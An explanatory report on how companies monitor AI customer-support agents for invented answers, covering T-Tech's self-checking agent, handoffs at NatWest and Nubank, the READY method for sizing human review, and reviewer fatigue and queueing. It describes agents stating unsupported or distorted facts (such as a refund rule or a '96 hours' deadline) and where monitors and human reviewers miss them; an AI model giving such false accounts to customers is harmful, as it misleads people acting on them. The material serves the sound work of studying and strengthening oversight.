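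Errors about how real things relate to each other are also hard to detect. In the false bereavement answer, the fare, the refund form and the 90-day period could all be real, and only the claim that a customer could apply after travelling was wrong. Automated Reasoning checks are better suited to detecting that error, if the airline has encoded the rule correctly.

A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't see its activations. It could run the finished text through a smaller model with a probe, since probes trained on one model also worked fairly well on other models' answers. The company would also have to pay to run the second model, and the probe tends to do worse on text from a larger model, which may encode facts that the smaller one doesn't.

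A company could use the probe's scores to decide which replies to hold, streaming those with low scores and pausing the rest for a policy check or human review. Most customers would wait very little. But even the best probe missed nearly 30% of invented details in long answers, so it would be safer to hold every reply about refunds or deadlines.

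## T-Tech's support agent: automatic checks, handoff and expert sampling

Checking every reply about money before sending it works only if customers can wait. The technology company T-Tech runs a support agent in a chat where a reply may take more than a minute. The agent answers questions from a bank's customers about a referral programme, which pays a bonus for inviting a friend. No employee approves its answers in advance. Stoianov and colleagues, who built the agent, reported in November 2026 that it checks its own drafts and hands some conversations to operators, and that experts grade a sample afterwards.

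### From question to reply

The agent uses the language model Qwen3.6-27B, which T-Tech trained further on past support conversations. It has seven tools for looking up the customer's applications and offers and for searching 12 documents of rules and common questions. The tools can only read records, so the agent can't pay a bonus or change an application. After each lookup, the agent either makes another or ends its turn in one of four ways:

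- **Answer:** it replies from the records and rules it has found.
- **Clarify:** it asks for a missing detail, such as which application the customer means.
- **Handoff:** it transfers the conversation to a human operator.
- **Exit:** it returns the customer to the general support menu because the subject has changed or the message contains no usable request.

The agent drafts an answer, checks it against the evidence and the response rules, and writes the final version. The same model does all three steps, so it may miss its own mistakes. When the developers tried this self-check on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the share of answers that an automatic judge flagged for hallucinations fell only from 17.5% to 15.8%. The share that addressed the customer's need also fell, from 86.0% to 82.9%.

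The agent hands a conversation to a person when the request needs powers it lacks, when the customer asks for a person, or when the customer keeps disputing its explanation. It does not hand over a conversation just because a question is difficult, if it can answer from its sources. These rules depend on the kind of request, not on how likely the answer is to be wrong, so a confident false answer about a bonus would normally reach the customer.

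### What human operators had told customers

T-Tech wanted the agent to learn from human operators' past replies, but first audited those replies with Walker, a checking agent based on GPT-5.2. Walker split each reply into individual claims, much as FinGround does, and looked for support in the rule documents and recorded customer data. It found full support for 74.8% of 8,680 factual claims. Only 54.8% of the 2,760 replies had no unresolved items, because the average reply contained about three claims.

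The roughly 2,190 claims without full support may still have been true, since operators could see records that the agent couldn't. About 1,130 of them concerned missing or unclear customer data, 580 concerned general rules missing from the documents, and 480 concerned how staff handle a case, such as whether they can reconsider a decision. A manual review suggested that operators had made errors in at most about 5% of the examples inspected.

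Walker's mistakes also inflate the total. In its test on 100 examples, about a third of its flags were wrong and it missed 10% of the unsupported claims. If the same rates applied here, about 1,450 of the 2,190 flags would be right and Walker would have missed about 160 other unsupported claims. The true share of claims without full support would then be closer to 19% than 25%.

T-Tech learned from the unresolved claims what its documents left out. One operator had told a customer that a status update could take up to 96 hours. Walker couldn't find this rule, so an editor added it. Without that addition, a strict monitor would have blocked a correct answer. The editing took about five days, and building the missing lookup tools took about a week.

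An agent trained simply to copy the operators could learn to state facts that it had no way of checking. The developers instead scored its practice answers mainly by this formula:

score = p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports its answer, and c measures how much of the operator's verified information the answer covers. Both run from 0 to 1. A fully supported answer that covers half the information scores 0.65, while one that covers everything but has a p of 0.5 scores 0.5. The full formula also rewards looking up the right documents and penalises breaking rules, such as by telling an invited friend how much the inviter will earn.

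The developers also tried rewarding c alone, and the judge then flagged 76.7% of answers. Rewarding p alone cut this to 24.8%, but the agent addressed the customer's need in 61.8% of cases, down from 86.8%.

### The test against the scripted bot

For eight days, T-Tech randomly assigned customers to the new agent or to its existing bot, which sorted requests into 29 types and followed fixed scripts. Each system handled more than 17,500 conversations.

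| Measure | Scripted bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Operator time per user | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Operator time fell by 30.4%. The fall in repeat contact suggests that the agent wasn't just closing conversations without solving the problem, though some customers may have given up. The difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant, and only about one in ten customers answered the survey.

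The lower error rate provides little evidence about fabricated claims because the published breakdown has no category for false statements. Most of the improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to the customer's need, which experts found in 17.1% of the scripted bot's interactions and 1.5% of the agent's. Unrelated advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, although the increase may be due to chance.

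The test also can't show whether the agent was more accurate than human operators, because it had no group that only operators served. Borovkov and colleagues made that comparison for an earlier T-Tech system and found no significant difference in quality, but operators still handled the steps the system was unsure about.

### Different error rates for the same agent

A separate expert review found critical errors in five of 722 conversation segments (0.7%) from the main test. T-Tech's limit of 5% was fairly loose, since it would have allowed about 36. The automatic judge flagged 8.6% of the same agent's answers in offline tests, but that rate measures something different.

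| Rate | What counted | Who judged | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | Text answers with an unsupported or distorted claim or a broken response rule | GPT-5.5 | 500 past cases that the old bot had passed to operators |
| 0.6% | Answers with a factual claim that the agent's evidence didn't support | Human assessors | 800 live conversations in an earlier trial |
| 9.3% | Interactions with any consultation error | Human assessors | A sample from the main test |
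| 0.7% | Segments with a critical consultation error | Human assessors | 722 segments from the main test |

The 8.6% includes answers that leave out required information, but assessors may not consider those omissions critical. The offline cases were also probably harder than average, because they were all cases the old bot had failed to finish. The gap between 8.6% and 0.7% therefore doesn't mean that the experts overlooked most of the errors, or that the agent became twelve times more accurate with live customers.

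The offline rate also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. When the developers had other models judge the same answers, GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.7% and Kimi K3 1.5%. All four models rated the deployed agent better than a version trained to imitate GPT-5.5, so an automatic judge can help a company choose between two versions of an agent even if it can't give a reliable error rate for either.

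The most direct measure of fabricated claims is the assessors' figure of 0.6%, compared with 5.0% for the version that imitated GPT-5.5. The 0.6% is close to the 0.8% of offline answers in which the judge found outside knowledge, but far below the 8.0% in which it found distorted evidence. Stoianov and colleagues give a made-up example of distortion in which the rules say a status is updated within 96 hours, but the agent tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. An assessor who finds "96 hours" in the source might accept the answer.

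### How the experts sampled and graded

T-Tech's assessors are employees who train in the subject and must pass an exam based on examples with known grades. For the online tests, they assessed random samples from each system, mixed together, without knowing which system had written a reply or how the automatic judge had scored that reply. They could see customer records, which they needed to notice when a reply applied a correct rule to the wrong case.

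An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category. This nearly eliminates isolated false alarms, but it can miss errors that are hard to notice. If each assessor independently has a 70% chance of noticing an error, a majority will notice it 84% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the figure falls to 32%.

Human graders missed faults when the developers tested the automatic judge. At least three people reviewed each of 1,025 answers. The judge flagged 74% of the answers that at least one person had flagged, and 83% of its flags were on answers that a person had also flagged. The developers then re-examined every answer on which the judge and the human graders disagreed, and some that both had flagged.

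The developers found 103 real errors that the judge had missed and 109 faulty answers whose faults the human reviewers hadn't reported. The reviewers had flagged nothing in 40 of these answers. In the other 69, they had flagged currency symbols garbled by the review software and missed the actual fault. The developers decided these cases themselves, which may have favoured their judge. Still, people and the judge evidently caught different errors, so using both should find more than either alone.

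Twelve evaluators graded a daily sample of 400 chats from the earlier T-Tech system. Three of them scored each chat independently, so each evaluator graded 100 chats a day, which leaves less than five minutes per chat in an eight-hour day. They deducted points from 100 according to the severity of the errors. The scoring form separated misinformation with "critical consequences" from less serious misinformation, and had separate entries for failing to tell the customer something and for failing to escalate.

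Borovkov and colleagues chose a sample size of 400 chats to estimate the average score to within about three points. Assuming a standard deviation of 30, the margin of error is 1.96 × 30 / √400, or 2.9 points. A sample of this size is much less useful for tracking rare errors. At a critical error rate of 0.7%, it would contain about three critical errors, and finding six the next day could easily be chance. A company would have to combine many days' samples to tell whether the rate had doubled.

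### Five weeks after launch

The agent then went into regular use. Over the four full weeks from 21 September to 18 October 2026, it closed 84.4% to 87.8% of conversations without an operator, more than in the test. The average satisfaction score was about 4.1, down from 4.38 in the test.

Experts found errors in 1,644 of the 13,615 consultations they reviewed on 19 days, or 12.1%. This is higher than the 9.3% in the test, but the test sample was much smaller and the mix of conversations may have changed. The 12.1% includes errors of every severity. T-Tech did not publish a critical error rate for this period, so it is unclear whether the agent stayed below the 5% limit after launch.

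Errors in about one in ten conversations may not be unusual. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial platform's support agent that reviewers judged accurate in 89.5% of 1,508 live sessions. An older system scored 79.0% in a sample of the same size, though the platform didn't assign customers to the two systems at random.

### What 90 seconds allows

T-Tech set a p95 latency limit of 90 seconds, measured from the arrival of the customer's message to the end of the reply, including time spent in a queue and looking up records. The agent stayed within this limit on every day of monitoring, though the limit is not a measure of the typical delay.

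The limit is workable because chat customers can send a question, do something else and read the reply later. A phone caller would probably hang up after 90 seconds of silence, so a voice agent would need a much faster check, or would have to say that it was looking into the question and call back.

The extra time lets the agent reason before it answers. The offline judge flagged 15.3% of the deployed agent's answers with reasoning switched off, 12.7% with a limit of 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 8.6% with the 5,000-token limit that T-Tech chose, and 8.4% with no limit. A phone agent that had to skip the reasoning might therefore make nearly twice as many of these errors. A 90-second limit could also leave time for a separate monitor, such as Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which take 5 to 15 seconds each.

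### Handoff at NatWest

Some agents' main task is to hand the customer to the right person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that asks customers about suspicious or disputed payments. It classifies each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, so that the right specialist team can take over.

A second component checks for reasons to end the automated chat early, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. More than 90% of its handoffs were appropriate (precision), and it made more than 90% of the necessary handoffs (recall). The researchers measured both with a set of trigger phrases, but a frightened customer may not use any of them.

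As with FinGround's flags, precision would fall if few customers needed a handoff. Suppose half of the test conversations needed one and both rates were exactly 90%. If only 5% of real conversations needed one, precision would fall to about 32%, and most customers whom the system transferred early could have stayed in the chat. The bank might accept this, since an unnecessary transfer usually does less harm than leaving a vulnerable customer with a bot.

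Most of the other tests used about 3,000 synthetic cases, in which a language model played a customer, drawing on phone transcripts and case records. The best model classified these cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's experts played the customers, the average improvement over several rounds was 16.0%. The two figures may come from different models, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about synthetic results.

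Automatic ratings matched expert ratings 79% to 92% of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration. An automatic monitor may therefore be least reliable at detecting the distress that should lead to a handoff.

The platform that Wu and colleagues studied also uses handoffs to correct its agent. When a conversation reaches an employee, the screen shows the agent's attempted answer and up to 50 help articles it had considered. The employee marks the right one, and the developers use these marks to improve the search. This costs less than a separate review, but it misses false answers that customers accepted without asking for a person.

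### Nubank's five support agents

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five of the support agents at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. They deal with card delivery, overdue debts, credit limits, card management and product questions. An agent transfers the customer when it has low confidence in its answer, can't retrieve the data it needs or meets a situation its instructions don't cover. The researchers don't report how often these transfers catch a false answer.

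Nubank does most of its checking before it releases a new version. For the card-delivery agent, three analysts labelled past conversations on points such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The developers then tuned automatic judges to match those labels. On four such points, the judges were right 73% to 89% of the time.

The delivery data check, the one most relevant to false statements, had the lowest score. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 57% on that check. The highest score came from a test on only about 27 examples, where the same strategy would have scored 78%.

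Language models using the tuned instructions often agreed, but models that agree can all be wrong. Nubank therefore uses the judges to discard weak versions and tries the rest on 1% to 5% of customers before releasing them more widely. Among the card-delivery versions, those in which the judges found fewer faults generally had more satisfied customers.

Nubank measures satisfaction mainly by asking customers, straight after a support conversation, how likely they are to recommend the company. The five AI agents scored between 1 and 24 points below expert human agents, with the largest gap for overdue debts. This comparison probably makes the AI agents look better than they are, because they pass cases they can't handle to people. Satisfaction scores also can't replace accuracy checks, since a customer may be happy with a false answer until they act on it. Jake Moffatt, for example, had no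 reason to complain on the day Air Canada's chatbot said to apply for the discount later.

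## READY and the cost of human review

T-Tech's agent hands conversations to people based on the type of request, and Nubank's agents do so partly based on their own confidence. A company could also start with the accuracy it needs and calculate how many cases its staff must check to reach it. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is a method for doing this, and *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 16 AI systems.

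Many companies already rely on people to check their agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers whose agents were in use or on trial. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% had people check whether outputs were correct, and 52% used a language model as a judge. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on people, but respondents could choose several methods. The figure also covers checks made during development, so the share of companies where people approve answers before release may be much lower. Of the 60 developers who answered another question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

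### How READY calculates the share of cases to review

Chatrath and colleagues used 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, gives a verdict and states its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

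reliability = (1 − e) × a + e × h

Here e is the share of cases that people review, a is the share of unreviewed answers that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

READY uses half of the cases to choose the threshold that requires the least review while keeping the estimated reliability five percentage points above the target. It then applies this threshold to the other half, and the system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

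For a target of 76%, Claude Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of the second half to review. About 83.7% of its unreviewed answers were right, and the researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right:

0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.856

The lower bound was 82.6%, so Sonnet 5 qualified easily.

### Why two equally accurate systems need different amounts of review

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than Sonnet 5 on the first half of the cases, but needed about a third more review.

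| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the half of answers it was most confident about | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| AUROC | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Cases needing review for a 76% target | 39.2% | 29.6% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, so stated confidence was a weak guide for both systems, but it was better at separating Sonnet 5's errors from its right answers. Roughly 70% of Sonnet 5's errors were in the less confident half of its answers, compared with 62% of GPT-5.4's. Reviewers who start with the least confident answers will therefore find a larger share of Sonnet 5's errors than of GPT-5.4's for the same amount of work.

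The difference between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 in the share of cases sent to review depends on the target. At a target of 71%, the two systems sent almost the same share, although GPT-5.4 failed to qualify. At 80%, GPT-5.4 needed to send 59.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed to send 41.6%.

A system with a better AUROC can still need more human review if it reports only a few confidence levels, because that leaves few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used so few levels that it could qualify for the 76% target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC of all 16 systems but needed human review for 61.9% of cases, because its nearest available threshold was much stricter than necessary. MiniMax-M3, which was equally accurate, needed review for 33.9%.

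Accuracy can also vary between samples. The paper's figures imply that Sonnet 5 was correct on about 75% of the second half of the cases and GPT-5.4 on about 69%. A company that compared them only on the first half would have thought they were equally accurate.

### What happens if reviewers make mistakes

READY assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time. No reviewers took part in the study, but Chatrath and colleagues repeated the calculation with other values.

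| Reviewed cases that end up right | Review needed: GPT-5.4 | Review needed: Sonnet 5 | Average for all systems and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 53.0% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 38.9% |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but the quality of the confidence scores matters much more when reviewers are weaker. To meet the 76% target, the arrangement had to reach 81% on the first half of the cases. If only 80% of reviewed cases end up right, more than 81% of the unreviewed answers have to be right, so the system can release without review only the answers it is most confident about.

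Weak review also limits the reliability a company can achieve. Under the 90% assumption, no system could exceed 90% reliability, and to reach 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

The 90% figure is probably optimistic. It includes cases the agent had already got right, so it doesn't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. The paper's figures imply that of the 111 cases Sonnet 5 sent to review, about 61 were already right and 50 were wrong. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct about 39 of the 50 wrong answers, or 78%, and leave all the right ones unchanged. Participants in the last Microsoft study caught 54% of wrong answers. If reviewers corrected that share, about 79% of the reviewed cases would end up right, which is close to the first row of the table.

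*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar arrangement for food benefits in the United States. The main scenario assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When either rate was lowered to 60%, 17 jurisdictions could still reach their target by reviewing only the flagged cases. Lowering either rate has the same effect because the share of detectable errors corrected is the product of the two, so a company gains as much from improving its reviewers as from improving its monitor by the same proportion.

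### When an answer is worth reviewing

READY's main calculation counts every error equally, but a false statement about a $600 refund usually does more harm than one about a $20 fee. A company can allow for this by comparing the expected cost of an answer with and without review.

Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being wrong and that an uncaught error costs L. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. Review costs k, including the cost of the delay, and reviewers catch a share c of errors, so the expected cost becomes k + p × (1 − c) × L. Review is worthwhile when this is lower:

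k + p × (1 − c) × L < p × L

k < p × c × L

p > k / (c × L)

In a made-up example, suppose k is $3 and c is 0.7. The $3 covers three minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour ($1.50) and a 15-minute delay at 10 cents a minute ($1.50).

| Loss from an uncaught error | Calculation | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | 3 / (0.7 × 600) | 0.7% |
| $20 | 3 / (0.7 × 20) | 21% |

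If 2% of answers are wrong and the company can't tell which are doubtful, it should review every answer with $600 at stake and none with $20 at stake. With a monitor, the company can also consider how likely each answer is to be wrong. In the earlier example, where 2% of claims were false, 23% of the claims the monitor flagged were false, compared with 0.2% of those it passed. At these rates, even a flagged $20 claim is just worth reviewing, while a claim that passes is worth reviewing only if an error would cost about $2,000 or more.

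A less careful reviewer raises the threshold, because each review prevents less harm. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted student writing, 639 participants caught an average of 54% of 12 planted errors, including fabricated citations. With c at 0.54, the thresholds rise to 0.9% and 28%. The unreviewed answers are no safer at these higher thresholds, so the company should improve its reviewers or its agent before it pays for more reviews.

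The rule also leaves out false alarms. If reviewers wrongly hold back a share f of correct answers, and each costs d to put right, the threshold becomes:

p > (k + f × d) / (c × L + f × d)

With f at 5% and d at $10, the thresholds are 0.8% and 24%, so false alarms matter more when the possible loss is small.

The hardest number to obtain is p. READY uses confidence scores only to rank answers, but this rule needs an actual probability, and a model's stated confidence can be far from how often it is right. When the 16 systems answered that a case was medically ambiguous, their average confidence was 80%, but only 34% of those answers were right. A company should instead estimate p by grading past answers and calculating how often those with a given confidence score, subject or monitor verdict were wrong.

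No published study seems to give the cost of reviewing one AI answer in finance or customer support, but some report how long review takes. Borovkov and colleagues found that removing a compulsory final confirmation at a support desk saved 38 seconds per customer. Participants in the last Microsoft study took almost four minutes per answer. At $30 an hour, the reviewer's time alone would cost between about 32 cents and $2.

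### How waiting grows with load

The cost of delay depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose one reviewer takes three minutes per case on average, so they can finish at most 20 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is:

T = 3 minutes / (1 − load)

The load is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up.

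| Load | Cases per hour | Average time to completion | Time within which 95% of cases are complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 80% | 16 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 18 | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 60 minutes | 3 hours |

Increasing the load from 16 to 19 cases an hour makes the average time four times as long. Reviewers can't use quiet periods to work on cases that haven't arrived, and at 95% load they have very little spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell. These are long-run averages for cases handled in order of arrival, and they don't account for the breaks and predictable rush hours of a real support desk.

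The difference between the two systems in READY would greatly affect how long customers wait. Suppose that an agent gives 48 answers an hour and one person reviews the share that READY calculated. With Sonnet 5's 29.6%, the reviewer is busy 71% of the time and a case takes about 10 minutes. With GPT-5.4's 39.2%, the reviewer is busy 94% of the time and a case takes about 51 minutes, five times as long, although the reviewer does only a third more work.

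Longer waits also change which answers are worth reviewing. At 95% load, the delay in the earlier example costs $6 instead of $1.50, so k rises to $7.50 and the thresholds rise to 1.8% and 54%. Even $7.50 is too low, because each extra case also delays the cases behind it.

Some services can't use pre-release review. T-Tech's limit, for example, is 90 seconds, but an average case takes three minutes even with no queue. Other agents have more time. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of the 53 developers who answered a question about delays could accept response times of minutes or longer. Many of those agents do background work for employees, who can do other things while they wait.

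### Attention over many reviews

The queue calculation assumes that reviewers work as well on the hundredth case as on the first. Mitchell and colleagues argue that they don't, and connect approval fatigue with a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails. A support employee who only approves replies may forget how to work out a refund.

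Reviewers may also fail to notice when an AI system gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians made diagnoses with an AI system whose reliability declined during the experiment. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and only 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system. Their average trust in the system fell somewhat, so some may have reacted to the errors without recognising a pattern. A company still shouldn't rely on its reviewers to report that a new version of an agent has started inventing deadlines.

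The evidence on rare errors is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment found only weak signs that the caution prompted by a visible failure soon fades. In an earlier study of 12 people, also by Dissanayake and colleagues, users accepted plausible outputs without checking them thoroughly and recognised their lapses only afterwards. Neither study varied how common errors were.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment that could give a better answer. A reviewer checks a brief on three companies' quarterly results. The brief contains either one wrong figure or none. The experimenter sets how often errors occur, tells the reviewer the rate, and counts how many lines of the accounts the reviewer looks up. The reviewer has so far been a language model, so the results don't apply directly to people. Researchers could run the same test with accountants, setting the error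 rate at 50% for some and 2% for others.

### Ways to relieve reviewers

#### Fewer and better-chosen cases

Sending reviewers fewer cases shortens the queue, and choosing those cases better means that more of them contain errors. The choice can depend on more than stated confidence. Chatrath and colleagues also tested a policy that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to review, along with other low-confidence answers. On average it needed slightly less review, 48.9% of cases instead of 53.0%, because indeterminate verdicts were wrong more often. They had expected the policy to waste reviewers' time. Similarly, if a support desk's records show that its agent often gets exceptions to a rule wrong, the desk could send all replies about exceptions to a person.

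A monitor could also look for evidence in an agent's trace that contradicts its claims, and pass those cases to a reviewer with the evidence marked. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which cites READY, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. However, a language model made these judgments. The study also included only failed runs, so it can't show how many false alarms such a monitor would raise.

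A good threshold can also stop working when customers start asking different questions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *RouteNLP*, tested a system that passes uncertain answers to a larger language model instead of a person. They set its thresholds so that at most 5% of answers would be both inadequate and not passed on. The measured rate was 4.2%, but it rose to 8.1% when the subject matter changed.

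For this reason, reviewers should still check a random sample of the answers that look safe. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do this. A language model scores each answer, and experts check the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. This is probably the best first step when reviewers are overloaded, since it reduces their work and lets the team find problems that the scoring misses.

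#### Planted test errors

A company can plant errors to measure what share its reviewers catch and to give them immediate feedback, which seemed to help participants in two of the earlier experiments. No published trial seems to have tested planted errors on employees who review an AI agent's replies, so it is uncertain whether they would benefit.

The company would need about 80 planted errors to estimate a catch rate near 70% to within ten percentage points. A reviewer who handles 16 real cases an hour and sees one planted error for every 20 real cases would take about 13 eight-hour days to review all 80. The planted errors must be as subtle as real ones, or the company will overestimate the catch rate. The software must also keep every planted error from reaching a customer.

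These tests need spare capacity. At 80% load, adding one planted case for every 20 real ones raises the average time to completion from 15 to about 19 minutes. At 95% load, the same addition raises the load to 99.75%, and the formula gives an average of 20 hours.

#### Rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue and making sure they keep their subject skills. Their position paper doesn't report a trial of a rotation schedule. Rotation won't shorten the queue, because someone still has to review each case. Rotation might help more if reviewers spent part of the day answering customers themselves, since they would then practise the calculations they have to check.

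#### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can shorten completion times even if each reviewer handles as many cases as before. If two people share one queue at 95% load, the average time to completion falls from 60 minutes to about 31, because a free reviewer can take the next case while the other is busy with a long one.

If both people instead check the same answers, they catch more errors but do up to twice the work. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors independently would together catch 91%. Their results are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose every reviewer catches the easiest half of the errors and has a 40% chance of catching each of the others. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only 82%. Reviewers may also check less carefully if each relies on the other, as Deloitte and the government department may have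 done.

A company can use the threshold rule to decide when to pay for a second review. If an answer with $600 at stake has a 2% chance of being wrong and one reviewer approves it, the remaining chance is about 0.6%. That is just below the 0.7% threshold, so a second review isn't worth the cost. If the initial chance was 5%, about 1.6% remains after the first approval, and a second review is worthwhile if that reviewer would catch 70% of the remaining errors. The second reviewer is more likely to catch those errors if they look up the policy and the customer's record before seeing the first reviewer's decision.
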